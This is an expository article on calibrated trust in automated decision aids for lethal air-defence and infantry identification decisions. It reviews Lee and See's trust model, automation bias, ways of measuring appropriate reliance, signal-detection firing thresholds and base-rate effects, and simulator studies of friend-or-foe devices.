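# Calibrated trust in automated decision aids for lethal decisions made under time pressure

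## Trust in automation and its three bases

Calibrated trust is a concept from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. A person's trust in an automated system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that the person follows its good advice and rejects its bad advice. Researchers developed the idea by studying autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. It now also applies to decisions to kill, because soldiers, sailors and targeting staff increasingly have a machine's recommendation in front of them when they decide on the use of force. These machines are decision aids, which classify, rank or recommend but leave a person to decide or to veto.

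Suppose an aircraft is 10 kilometres from a warship and closing at 250 metres a second. It will arrive in 40 seconds, and an interceptor missile needs part of that time to reach it. The decision aid at the air-defence console labels the aircraft hostile and recommends a shot. The operator has time for perhaps one check, such as whether the aircraft has answered the IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. It has not, which could mean that it is an enemy or an ally with a broken transponder. If the label is a false alarm, meaning that the aid has called a friendly or civilian aircraft hostile, the shot kills people who posed no threat. Killing members of one's own or allied forces is called fratricide, and Patriot missile batteries committed it over Iraq in 2003. If the label is correct and the operator holds fire, the ship's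 crew may die. The aid can also miss, meaning that it fails to label a hostile aircraft hostile, and then the operator gets no prompt.

The operator cannot reconstruct in those 40 seconds how the aid arrived at its label. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides people's use of automation in such conditions, when a full understanding of the machine is impractical and no procedure fits the situation. They add that trust does not fully determine use, and much of the theory concerns the gap between the two.

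### Attitude, intention and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They draw on a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances permit. The operator on the warship, for example, may believe that the aid got most of its labels right in the last exercise. That belief shapes the operator's trust, which in turn shapes the intention to fire if the aid recommends it. Firing is then reliance, the behaviour of acting on an aid's output or on its silence. (Some researchers, following work by Meyer in 2001, use "compliance" for responding to an alert and "reliance" only for staying passive while the aid is quiet. Here "reliance" covers both.) A questionnaire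 can measure trust, but only a record of what people did can measure reliance.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about managers and employees in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They distinguish this willingness from the act of taking the risk and from the perceptions that contribute to it, which concern the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. A person compares the level of trust with the risk in the situation and takes the risk if the trust is greater.

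Their definition requires the trusted party to appear to act of its own will, a condition that machines meet poorly. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. On a strict reading, the operator cannot trust a classification algorithm either, and can only gamble on it. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, but they partly resolve the difficulty by arguing that it embodies its designers' intentions and that users often attribute motives to it anyway.

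Lee and See define trust as an attitude rather than an intention because an intention also depends on other things, such as workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill. An exhausted operator may intend to follow an aid that they think is poor, and a researcher who treats that intention as trust would overlook the effect of exhaustion.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, think the two camps disagree mostly about a name. They rename trust as an attitude "perceived trustworthiness". In their account, a person weighs this against perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. A driver, for example, may sincerely praise a car navigation system and still take the usual road. More importantly, Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that someone can perceive a system's trustworthiness accurately and still make the wrong decision about using it, because they misjudge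 the risk of doing without it or are unusually averse to one kind of loss.

In the warship case, then, calibrated trust does not guarantee a sound decision to fire. The operator may know that four in ten of the aid's hostile labels are wrong and still fire for fear of losing the ship. Whether that is an error depends on how one weighs the crew's lives against those in the aircraft, and better calibration cannot settle that question. The word "vulnerability" raises a related problem, because both definitions assume that the person who trusts is the one who stands to lose. That assumption fits a crew under attack, but it fits much less well when a targeting officer approves a strike from a safe distance, since the people physically exposed to the aid's mistakes are strangers who never chose to trust it. The officer risks failing to hit the right target and may later face legal or disciplinary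 consequences.

From here on, trust means the attitude, as in Lee and See.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the possible grounds for trust in automation into three: what the automation achieves, how it works, and why it was built.

*Performance* is the aid's current and past record, including its reliability and predictability. The warship's operator might know it from exercises, test reports and months of watching labels appear beside contacts that later turned out to be airliners. But a peacetime record consists almost entirely of harmless traffic. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 contacts are hostile, a base rate of 1 percent, and that the aid labels 9 of those 10 hostile, along with 5 percent of the 990 harmless contacts. It gets about 95 percent of all contacts right, but it also produces roughly 50 false alarms for 9 correct warnings. Its predictive value, the probability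 that a contact it labels hostile really is hostile, is therefore only about 15 percent. An operator who assumes the next hostile label is 95 percent likely to be right has miscalibrated trust, even though the 95 percent figure is accurate. Conversely, a crew that has seen fifty false alarms in quiet waters may discount the label during a real raid, when the base rate and therefore the predictive value are much higher.

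*Process* is how well the aid's algorithms suit the situation. Operators judge this from training and from any display of intermediate results, such as a line showing that speed, altitude and the missing IFF reply produced the label. Their trust becomes miscalibrated when they misunderstand how the algorithms work. An operator who believes the aid weighs many independent signs will treat its hostile label and the missing IFF reply as two pieces of evidence that agree. If the algorithm relied mainly on the missing reply, the operator is counting the same evidence twice. Lee and See recommend that designers show intermediate results and simplify the algorithms. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable aid may sometimes be the better choice, because people can tell when to believe it.

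*Purpose* concerns what the designers intended the aid to do and whether the present use falls within that intent. Operators learn this mainly from manuals, doctrine and briefings. Suppose engineers built the aid to defend a fleet on the open ocean against a mass of incoming missiles. They would have accepted many false alarms to avoid a single miss, since nothing else was likely to be in the sky. Using the same aid beside a busy civil air corridor is outside its purpose, even if every component works. A crew that trusts it there because "it was built to protect us" overlooks the setting it was built for. Misunderstanding the purpose can also cause distrust. If a crew has heard that the aid is for aircraft, it may dismiss a correct warning of a drone, even though the designers provided for drones.

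The three bases come from research on couples. In 1985 Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described trust between partners as growing from predictability through dependability to faith. Muir applied this scheme to machines in 1987 and expected trust in automation to pass through similar stages. Lee and Moray gave the bases their present names in a 1992 study of a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose pumps and heaters people could control manually or automatically. Participants rated trust on separate scales. Changes in the plant's output showed up most in the ratings of performance, while the presence or absence of a fault showed up most in the ratings of process, which is some evidence that people distinguish between these two bases.

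The idea that trust develops in stages has less support. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that the order was reversed, with faith first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated that study with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See had already proposed dropping the stages. In their account, people build trust from whatever information they have, and Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything. A crew newly posted to an air-defence system is in much the same position. It has learned something about the system's purpose and process from the manual and the course, but knows almost nothing about its performance in combat. Lee and See also report that trust resting on a single basis tends to be fragile,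 so one visible failure might badly damage such a crew's trust.

### The loop, and where it breaks

Lee and See's model is a feedback loop. The operator forms beliefs about the aid from information that comes mostly through a display and partly through reputation and gossip. These beliefs shape trust, which combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of using the aid to form an intention to rely on it. The intention becomes reliance unless something prevents it, such as a lack of time or a wrongly configured system. The operator then sees what happened and revises the beliefs.

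Self-confidence can reverse the effect of trust. In Lee and Moray's later work, operators tended towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and towards the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the pasteurisation plant. A time-series model combining trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. That is a strong result for psychology, but the task had much lower stakes than a lethal decision, since a bad decision spoils milk.

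The same experiments showed that trust has inertia. A fault lowered trust over several trials, and the recovery took time as well. Lee and See describe the change with a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form one can write as

τ · dT/dt = C − T

where T is trust, C is the capability that the operator observes, and τ is a time constant. When capability suddenly changes, the gap between C and T shrinks exponentially, to about 37 percent of its original size after one interval of τ. In the laboratory τ covered a few trials, each with a visible result. An engagement of 40 seconds is at most one trial. The trust that an operator uses in it is therefore the trust that they brought to the console, and whatever calibration they are going to have must come from before.

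In the studies that Lee and See review, trust depends more on an automated system's worst behaviour than on its average behaviour, and a small unpredictable fault reduces trust more than a large constant one because people learn to work around the constant one. Early failures continue to lower trust even after reliability improves. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60 to 90 percent depending on the task, and Lee and See conclude that no single threshold exists.

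The loop can also stall when operators distrust an aid, because they seldom use it and so learn little that could change their minds. Two people who start with slightly different levels of trust can end up with one relying on the machine almost always and the other almost never. The severity of this problem depends on the kind of automation. Operators can see what a pump controller does only while it is running the pump, whereas the air-defence crew can see how an aid labels contacts even if they never act on the labels.

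The crew often cannot find out what a contact really was. Operators of a pasteurisation plant can see its output within minutes. A crew that destroys an aircraft at long range may never learn what it was, and a crew that holds fire may learn only that nothing hit the ship, which proves little, because a hostile aircraft can turn away. The problem is worse with a list of human targets if nobody establishes afterwards who the dead were. Without knowing the outcome, operators cannot use it to revise their trust, and their confidence can grow merely because nobody complains. High trust makes this more likely. Lee found that operators monitored distrusted controllers more often than trusted ones, and Lee and See note that trust may therefore keep rising through occasional faults.

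### What a few seconds leave

Lee and See describe three ways people turn information into trust. In the *analytic* route, people reason deliberately from evidence. In the *analogical* route, they place the aid or the situation in a familiar category and trust it accordingly, with the help of rules, roles, reputation and gossip. In the *affective* route, they respond emotionally, becoming more confident when events confirm their expectations and uneasy when events violate them.

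For the operator at the console, the analytic route is a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, H the loss if a hostile contact gets through, and F the loss if the ship shoots down a friend or an airliner. If a hostile contact would certainly hit and the shot would certainly stop it, firing has the smaller expected loss when p exceeds F/(F + H). With equal numbers of lives on each side, the threshold is one half, far above the 15 percent of the peacetime example. The arithmetic is quick, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish p for this stretch of sky on this afternoon in the time available. Lee and See say that analytic accounts in general are a good standard for how much to trust but probably overstate how much analytic reasoning people do.

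That leaves the operator to judge by category or by feeling. The operator may go by whether the scene looks like the drill, or feel that the aid is "good" because the last crew praised it. Both approaches have some value. In a gambling experiment by Bechara and colleagues, which Lee and See cite, healthy players showed a skin response before risky choices, and began to avoid them, before they could say that those choices were risky. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex kept losing. An experienced operator's unease about a label may also be a response to something real. But the players had received feedback on every card, while an operator whose feelings were formed on harmless traffic has had no feedback on what a hostile contact looks like.

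Trust formed by either route also depends on things unrelated to an aid's accuracy. In experiments that Lee and See review, people relied more on target cues when the imagery was more realistic, and complied more with urgent warnings even when false alarms were frequent. In another experiment, rumours of a low false-alarm rate offset the slowing of responses that false alarms normally cause. Trust by category rests on how things normally go, so it can collapse or mislead when they don't. Much of this evidence comes from research on trust between people or from laboratory tasks with nothing at stake, so applying it to lethal decisions is an extrapolation. Lee and See themselves urge care in applying findings about trust in people to trust in machines.

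In Lee and See's model, a shortage of time prevents reliance, because their typical operator has to switch the automation on and may not manage it in time. With a decision aid, accepting the recommendation is often quicker than checking it, so a shortage of time can instead push people into reliance that their trust would not support. Lee and See advise giving the automation final authority for some time-critical decisions. That is unobjectionable for a pump, but for a weapon it would remove the person whose judgement the aid is meant to inform.

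In their 2015 review of 127 studies, Hoff and Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the setting and the person's current state, including fatigue and workload. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system, gained before and during use. Only situational trust can change much in those 40 seconds. Dispositional trust is different from gullibility. In one monitoring experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4 percent of automation failures when the machine's reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers.

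### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, one of Lee and See's three measures of how well trust fits the machine, is the match between a person's trust in an aid and the aid's capabilities. If 80 percent of an aid's "hostile" labels are correct and the operator expects about 80 percent to be, the operator's trust is calibrated. An operator who expects 99 percent overtrusts the aid, and one who expects 40 percent distrusts it.

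Resolution is how finely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an aid's hostile labels are right 95 percent of the time over open sea and 65 percent of the time near an air corridor, an operator whose trust moves only from 82 to 78 percent has poor resolution. With equal numbers of labels in each place, trust and capability both average 80 percent, so this operator looks perfectly calibrated despite trusting the aid too much near the corridor, where airliners fly.

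Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. An operator with high functional specificity may trust the aid to track a contact's position but doubt its identification of the contact. With high temporal specificity, an operator's trust drops when an enemy jams the radar and returns when the jamming stops. People can make some of these distinctions. In the pasteurisation studies, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

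When trust fits an aid poorly, people may over-rely on it, following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. The older literature, following Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper, calls these misuse and disuse. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its crew relied on a failed navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controls and lost their benefits.

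Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues linked it to highly reliable systems, which seem to strengthen people's impression that other cues are redundant and that they can hand over the whole task. Having other tasks to do at the same time makes the bias worse. People who monitored an automated system alongside other tasks missed failures that people who only monitored it almost always caught, and experienced pilots did no better. In one flight simulation, people were substantially better at detecting later failures after monitoring by hand for ten minutes.

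Automation bias and over-reliance overlap but are different. An operator who fires on the label without looking at anything else shows automation bias even if the contact turns out to be hostile. An operator who checks the IFF result, the flight path and the radio, finds nothing against the label, and shoots down an airliner has over-relied by definition, despite neglecting nothing. Moray has argued that some failures to catch a machine's errors are consistent with optimal monitoring, because checking takes time and attention, which a sensible person weighs against the chance of a fault. A single wrongful shot is therefore weak evidence about an operator's calibration.

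## Measuring whether reliance is calibrated

If a single wrongful shot reveals little about an operator's calibration, researchers need either a long run of decisions or some other evidence of trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. But a rating alone doesn't show whether an operator's trust matches the machine's reliability.

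### Asking people how much they trust an aid

In the most common questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, people rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two sets of ratings and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

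Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust are separate factors in how 1,485 people in the United States rated AI. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. The AI worked properly in one video and failed in the other. When the car failed, it did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian; when the chatbot failed, it claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A single-factor statistical model fitted the ratings badly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, though one standard measure of misfit was still 0.103, well above the recommended ceiling of 0.06. People who trusted the AI more usually distrusted it less (the correlation between the two scores was −0.70), but some both trusted and distrusted it.

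A single average hides people who both trust and distrust an aid. Suppose an air-defence operator gives every trust statement a 6, because the aid reliably finds incoming missiles, and every distrust statement a 6 as well, because it mislabels airliners. With the distrust items reverse-scored, the operator's average is 4.3, close to the 4 of someone with no opinion. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate users' trust, likewise argues that reverse scoring mixes two factors and loses information the distrust items could add.

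*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Handley and colleagues, 2017) instead used a theory-based scale whose questions follow Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose). In 2024, Yamani and colleagues compared this scale with the Jian scale in a factor analysis and found the two only weakly related. Two experiments that both report a rise in "trust" may therefore have measured different things, so pooling their results is risky.

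The three bases of trust may also be hard to separate before people have used a machine. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes another questionnaire based on Lee and See's model, tested on consumer products. Ratings given after using a product fell into three dimensions, as the model predicts, but ratings of initial trust fell into only two. A crew that has never seen its aid in combat is closer to the people rating their initial trust.

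The Jian scale detects gross failure. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, whether the AI worked or failed accounted for 45 percent of the variance in trust scores. But the scale can't show whether trust is calibrated, because its scores don't correspond to any measure of the aid's performance. If two thirds of an aid's hostile labels are correct, for example, there is no way to tell whether a trust rating of 5.5 out of 7 is too high. Researchers can instead ask operators how many of the next 100 hostile labels they expect to be correct, and compare the answer with the aid's record.

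### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

The alternative is to watch what people do. Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the operator either follows it or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows it | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

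Two rates measure whether reliance is calibrated. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of lawyers' use of AI, describes them as how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both are necessary because an operator could score perfectly on the first by firing on every hostile flag, or on the second by never firing.

Measuring how often people agree with the aid cannot replace measuring either rate. Suppose an aid flags 135 contacts as hostile, 90 correctly and 45 incorrectly, and three crews each fire on 90 of the 135.

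| Crew | Right flags followed | Wrong flags rejected | Agreement with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 45 of 45 | 67% |
| B | 60 of 90 | 15 of 45 | 67% |
| C | 45 of 90 | 0 of 45 | 67% |

Crew A makes no mistakes. Crew B fires on two thirds of the flags regardless of whether they are right. Crew C rejects only good advice and shoots down all 45 harmless aircraft. All three crews agree with the aid on two thirds of its flags, which is also the share of flags that are right, so a researcher who compared only those two figures would call all three crews calibrated.

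Agreement is nonetheless a popular measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that had at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which is more informative but still mixes the two kinds of error. The review excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, so these figures don't show how common such measures are in the wider literature.

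Even the two rates can give an aid too much credit. An operator may have identified a contact as hostile from its flight path before the flag appeared. Firing then counts as following good advice, although the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 counting only cases in which the person's first judgement differs from the aid's advice. Their "relative AI reliance" is how often a person who was wrong switches to the aid's correct answer. "Relative self-reliance" is how often a person who was right keeps that answer when the aid's advice is wrong. Suppose an operator is wrong at first on 40 contacts that the aid gets right, and switches on 30 of them. Relative AI reliance is then 75 percent. If the same operator is right at first on 20 contacts that the aid gets wrong, and keeps the right answer on 8, relative self-reliance is 40 percent. This operator usually accepts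 the aid's corrections, but also gives up more than half of the right answers that the aid disputes.

Ten of the 22 experiments used the first of these measures and nine used the second. Both require people to decide once without the aid and again with it, and 20 of the 22 experiments included such a procedure. The procedure is poorly suited to a decision that takes 40 seconds. An air-defence operator usually sees the contact and its label together, so there is no unaided judgement to compare with the final one. Requiring an unaided judgement would also change the behaviour under study, because it would make operators look at the evidence, which people with automation bias fail to do.

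Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise the more basic objection that researchers define trust calibration and appropriate reliance differently but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. In a typical experiment, the researcher varies how good the AI is and records whether reliance changes with it. This is a fair test of whether behaviour responds to quality, but it doesn't show what people believed about the AI, because two people with different beliefs can behave alike, as the firing calculation below shows.

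### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

The table of four outcomes assumes that the aid gives advice. Much of the time an air-defence aid gives none, and the crew takes its silence to mean that nothing hostile is approaching. Meyer distinguishes compliance with an alarm from reliance on silence. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn to ignore alarms, while misses should reduce reliance, because people learn to keep looking for themselves when the aid is quiet. A crew could respond to every flag and still watch the radar constantly, or neglect the radar and doubt every flag.

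Chancey and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind this division, which is that people have two kinds of trust, one in signals and one in their absence. In their study, 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while a separate signalling system gave warnings. They argue that trust explains how false alarms affect people's responses to alarms, but not how misses affect people's reliance on silence. In their account, trust can explain such effects only when the person faces an obvious choice and recognises a risk in depending on the system. Silence rarely forces a choice as an alarm does, because there is no particular moment when the operator decides to keep relying on it.

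People's responses to an aid's alarms and to its silence may be less separate than Meyer's scheme suggests. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014) summarise a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. An aid prone to false alarms made people less willing to act on its alarms and less willing to rely on its silence, whereas an aid prone to misses reduced only their willingness to rely on its silence. Zuniga and colleagues swap Meyer's meanings of "compliance" and "reliance", so readers of this literature have to check which convention an author follows.

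Zuniga and colleagues ran an experiment to test which property of an alarm people respond to. They built four alarms with the same sensitivity, meaning the same ability to tell a signal from noise, but different cutoffs for sounding. The alarm with the strictest cutoff detected 67 percent of signals and gave false alarms 3 percent of the time, while the one with the loosest detected 91 percent and gave false alarms 15 percent of the time. Sixty students each used one of the alarms in a simulated mine. They earned points by keeping a mouse pointer inside a moving box, and could earn 100 more by noticing when a cart in a hidden window was full, which a tone was supposed to announce.

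The students checked the cart after about 97 percent of tones, with no significant difference between the four alarms. They also checked without a tone equally often in each group, so neither the false alarms nor the misses seem to have affected them. The paper's explanation is that checking took almost no effort. A student who wrongly answered that the cart was full lost 50 points, but one who looked after a false alarm lost only a moment of play. Students had no reason to learn how good the alarm was, because they could always check whether it was right this time. At the air-defence console, a check uses up seconds that the crew may need for the shot. Measurements of reliance therefore depend on how much time and effort checking takes, and a laboratory study in which it takes very little may give little indication of how people behave when it takes more.

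The absence of an alarm is harder to check than an alarm, because the operator has to examine every unflagged contact on the screen instead of the one flagged as hostile. Williams makes the same point about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a citation that an AI has invented, but nothing in the document points to a precedent the AI has left out, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

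### When a flag justifies firing

Signal detection theory, from which the idea of sensitivity comes, also gives a standard for judging the operator's choice. It separates the evidence that a contact is hostile from the amount of evidence that one should require before acting. The amount depends on C_FA, the cost of a false alarm, and C_M, the cost of a miss. If p is the probability that the contact is hostile and correct decisions cost nothing, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA and holding fire one of p × C_M. Firing is therefore the better choice above the same threshold as in the warship example:

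p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a wrongful kill is five times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 percent.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 contacts are hostile, and that the aid flags 90 percent of the hostile contacts and 5 percent of the others. It flags 90 contacts correctly and 45 wrongly, which gives the 135 flags in the example of the three crews above. It also correctly leaves 855 harmless contacts unflagged, so it is right about 94.5 percent of all contacts. But only 90 of its 135 flags are correct, a predictive value of 67 percent. That is below the 83 percent threshold, so a flag alone does not justify firing.

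Suppose each wrongly destroyed contact counts as 5 units of harm and each hostile contact let through counts as 1. A crew that fires on every flag wrongly destroys 45 contacts and lets 10 hostile ones through, for a total of 235. A crew that never fires lets 100 hostile contacts through, for a total of 100. With these weights, a crew that always obeys an aid that is 94.5 percent accurate does more than twice as much harm as a crew that ignores it.

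The flag is still a good reason to look further. It raises the odds that a contact is hostile from 1:9 to 2:1, and a threshold of 5/6 corresponds to odds of 5:1. The operator therefore needs additional evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 2.5, meaning evidence that is at least 2.5 times as probable if the contact is hostile as if it is not. Suppose 95 percent of flagged hostile aircraft fail to answer a radio warning, but only 10 percent of flagged harmless ones do. Failure to answer then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, which is more than enough. A crew that fires only on flagged aircraft that fail to answer destroys about 86 hostile aircraft and 4 or 5 harmless ones, and the total harm falls from 235 to 37.

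The evidence has to be independent of what triggered the flag. Otherwise the operator counts it twice, as with the missing IFF reply. The 10 percent in this example is the rate among harmless aircraft that the aid has flagged, not among all harmless aircraft. If the aid flags aircraft mainly because they fail to answer, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.

The base rate changes the result far more than one would expect from the aid's overall accuracy. The figures below use the same aid and threshold of 83 percent, and the first row is the earlier peacetime example.

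| Hostile contacts per 1,000 | Aid right overall | Flags that are right | Further likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 15% | 27.5 |
| 100 | 94.5% | 67% | 2.5 |
| 500 | 92.5% | 95% | none |

The aid's overall accuracy is highest when few contacts are hostile, which is also when a flag is least likely to be correct. A flag alone meets the threshold only when more than about 22 percent of contacts are hostile. Even an operator who knows the aid's exact hit rate and false-alarm rate cannot tell whether a flag is enough without also knowing the share of contacts that are hostile at the time.

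Engineers can also move the aid's cutoff. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an equally sensitive aid that flagged only 1 percent of harmless contacts would detect about 73 percent of hostile ones. With 100 hostile contacts in 1,000, it would raise 73 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, a predictive value of 89 percent. Firing on a flag alone would then be justified, but the aid would miss 27 hostile contacts instead of 10. Whoever sets the cutoff therefore partly decides the trade-off between wrongful kills and misses before the crew sees anything, and a crew that does not know the setting will misjudge both flags and their absence.

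The threshold also shows why Benk and Sokol's objection matters in practice. A crew that fires on every flag in the middle row of the table may believe that 95 percent of flags are right, in which case its trust is miscalibrated. Or it may know that the figure is 67 percent and think a wrongful kill is less than twice as bad as losing the ship, which puts its threshold below 67 percent. The record of shots would be the same in both cases, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to ask the crew for its estimate as well as record its decisions.

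### Why the data are so scarce

Combat seldom produces enough cases to estimate either rate. A crew that rejects three wrong flags out of three has a perfect score, but a crew that rejects only 37 percent of wrong flags on average would get the same score about one time in twenty. To show with 95 percent confidence that a crew rejects at least 95 percent of wrong flags, an evaluator would need to see it reject 59 in a row. A simulator can produce 59 wrong flags in a few days. In the field, most crews will never fire at a real contact, and engineers may change the aid's software before enough cases accumulate.

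Crews often never learn what a contact was, and some outcomes are more likely to be recorded than others. If a crew follows a hostile flag and shoots down an airliner, the error becomes public and is counted as over-reliance. If the crew rejects the flag and the aircraft flies on, the case can't be counted as either a correct rejection or under-reliance unless someone later identifies the aircraft. Investigators can therefore count the known disasters but can't calculate the share of wrong flags that crews caught, because they don't know how many wrong flags there were.

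Benk and Sokol argue that for many decisions this difficulty is one of principle. Calibration requires what they call an oracle, an authority that can judge whether the AI's output was correct. They think calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which the possible states and consequences are known, but not "large-world" ones, in which people may still be working out their goals and options. In their view, a decision-theoretic standard like the threshold above works only once the problem is settled. The objection is only partly convincing for an approaching aircraft, which is either hostile or not, even if nobody ever learns which. It is stronger for a list of people to attack. Whether a man who drives for an armed group is correctly listed depends on a disputed definition, so no investigation of his life will settle the question.

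People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. There is no agreed way to weigh a ship's crew against the passengers of an airliner, and the ratio of five to one is only an illustration. Still, the arithmetic narrows the disagreement. With 100 hostile contacts in 1,000, everyone who thinks a wrongful kill is more than twice as bad as a miss should agree that a flag alone is not enough, whether their ratio is 3 or 50. With 10 in 1,000, firing on a flag alone makes sense only to someone who thinks a miss is at least 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful kill. That view isn't absurd if the contact might be either a missile aimed at a ship with hundreds of people aboard or a light aircraft. But the people responsible would have to defend that ratio, preferably before the crew went on watch.

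Simulations can provide enough cases with a known ground truth, because the experimenter decides what each contact is, but nobody dies when a participant is wrong. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. The reviewers warn that such participants may put in little effort, and that most tasks had a fixed right answer and involved one-off interactions. They also cite evidence that people over-rely less when the right answer matters more to them, but that evidence compared sending an unprofessional email to one's boss with judging the sentiment of a tweet. Extending the finding to a missile launch would be a guess, because fear might make operators examine the evidence more carefully or might make them more inclined to accept the quickest answer.

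Participants in a simulator risk points, embarrassment or at most a poor evaluation. If Chancey and colleagues are right that trust affects people's responses to alarms only when they see a risk in depending on the system, an experiment without a credible risk may record obedience that has little to do with trust. Experimenters can raise the stakes with money, rank or realistic imagery, but they cannot ethically let a wrong answer kill someone, so we don't know how much people's reliance in the simulator still differs from their reliance at a real console.

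## Friend-or-foe aids for soldiers: does stating an aid's reliability help?

Several simulator experiments on the decision to shoot imitate an identification device for infantry soldiers. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes the device as an interrogator on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on every friendly soldier's helmet. The interrogator sends a laser query to whoever the soldier is aiming at, and a working transponder decodes it and replies. A friendly soldier whose transponder has failed sends no reply. Aircraft identification friend or foe (IFF) systems work on the same principle and have the same weakness, which played a part in a Patriot shootdown over Iraq in 2003.

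### What a missing reply means

A reply is strong evidence that the person is a friend, unless an enemy has captured a helmet. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because civilians, allies whose armies never bought the device, and friends whose transponders have failed don't reply either. Silence therefore means "unknown", and a soldier who takes it to mean "enemy" risks the fratricide that the device is meant to prevent.

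How often a missing reply comes from an enemy depends on the mix of friends and enemies the soldier aims at, as well as on the equipment. The examples below assume that every working transponder replies.

| People the soldier aims at | Friendly transponders that fail | Silent people who are enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 40 enemies, 40 friends | 1 in 4 | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| 40 enemies, 40 friends | 1 in 2 | 40 of 60 (67%) |
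| 40 enemies, 40 friends, 40 civilians | 1 in 4 | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| 4 enemies, 76 friends | 1 in 4 | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The equipment is identical in the first, third and fourth rows. Greg Jamieson, a University of Toronto engineer who worked on several of the experiments, argues in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that a tool for identifying targets is in civilians' interest too. That may be true of an aid that can recognise a weapon or a uniform. But a transponder query can't distinguish a civilian from an enemy, and a soldier who takes the lack of a reply to mean an enemy puts civilians in more danger than they would face without the aid.

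### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Dzindolet and colleagues ran some of the earliest experiments on soldiers' identification aids, using students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. In a 2001 experiment, 91 students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and judged whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone, while others had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance at all three levels of reliability.

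*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies with the same kind of slides, which found the opposite problem. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid. Dzindolet's team had suggested in 2002 that this happens because people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so its mistakes stand out more than a person's would.

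The researchers told some students that the aid might err because it looked for human-like shapes, and other things, such as the shading of a tree, could resemble one. This explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

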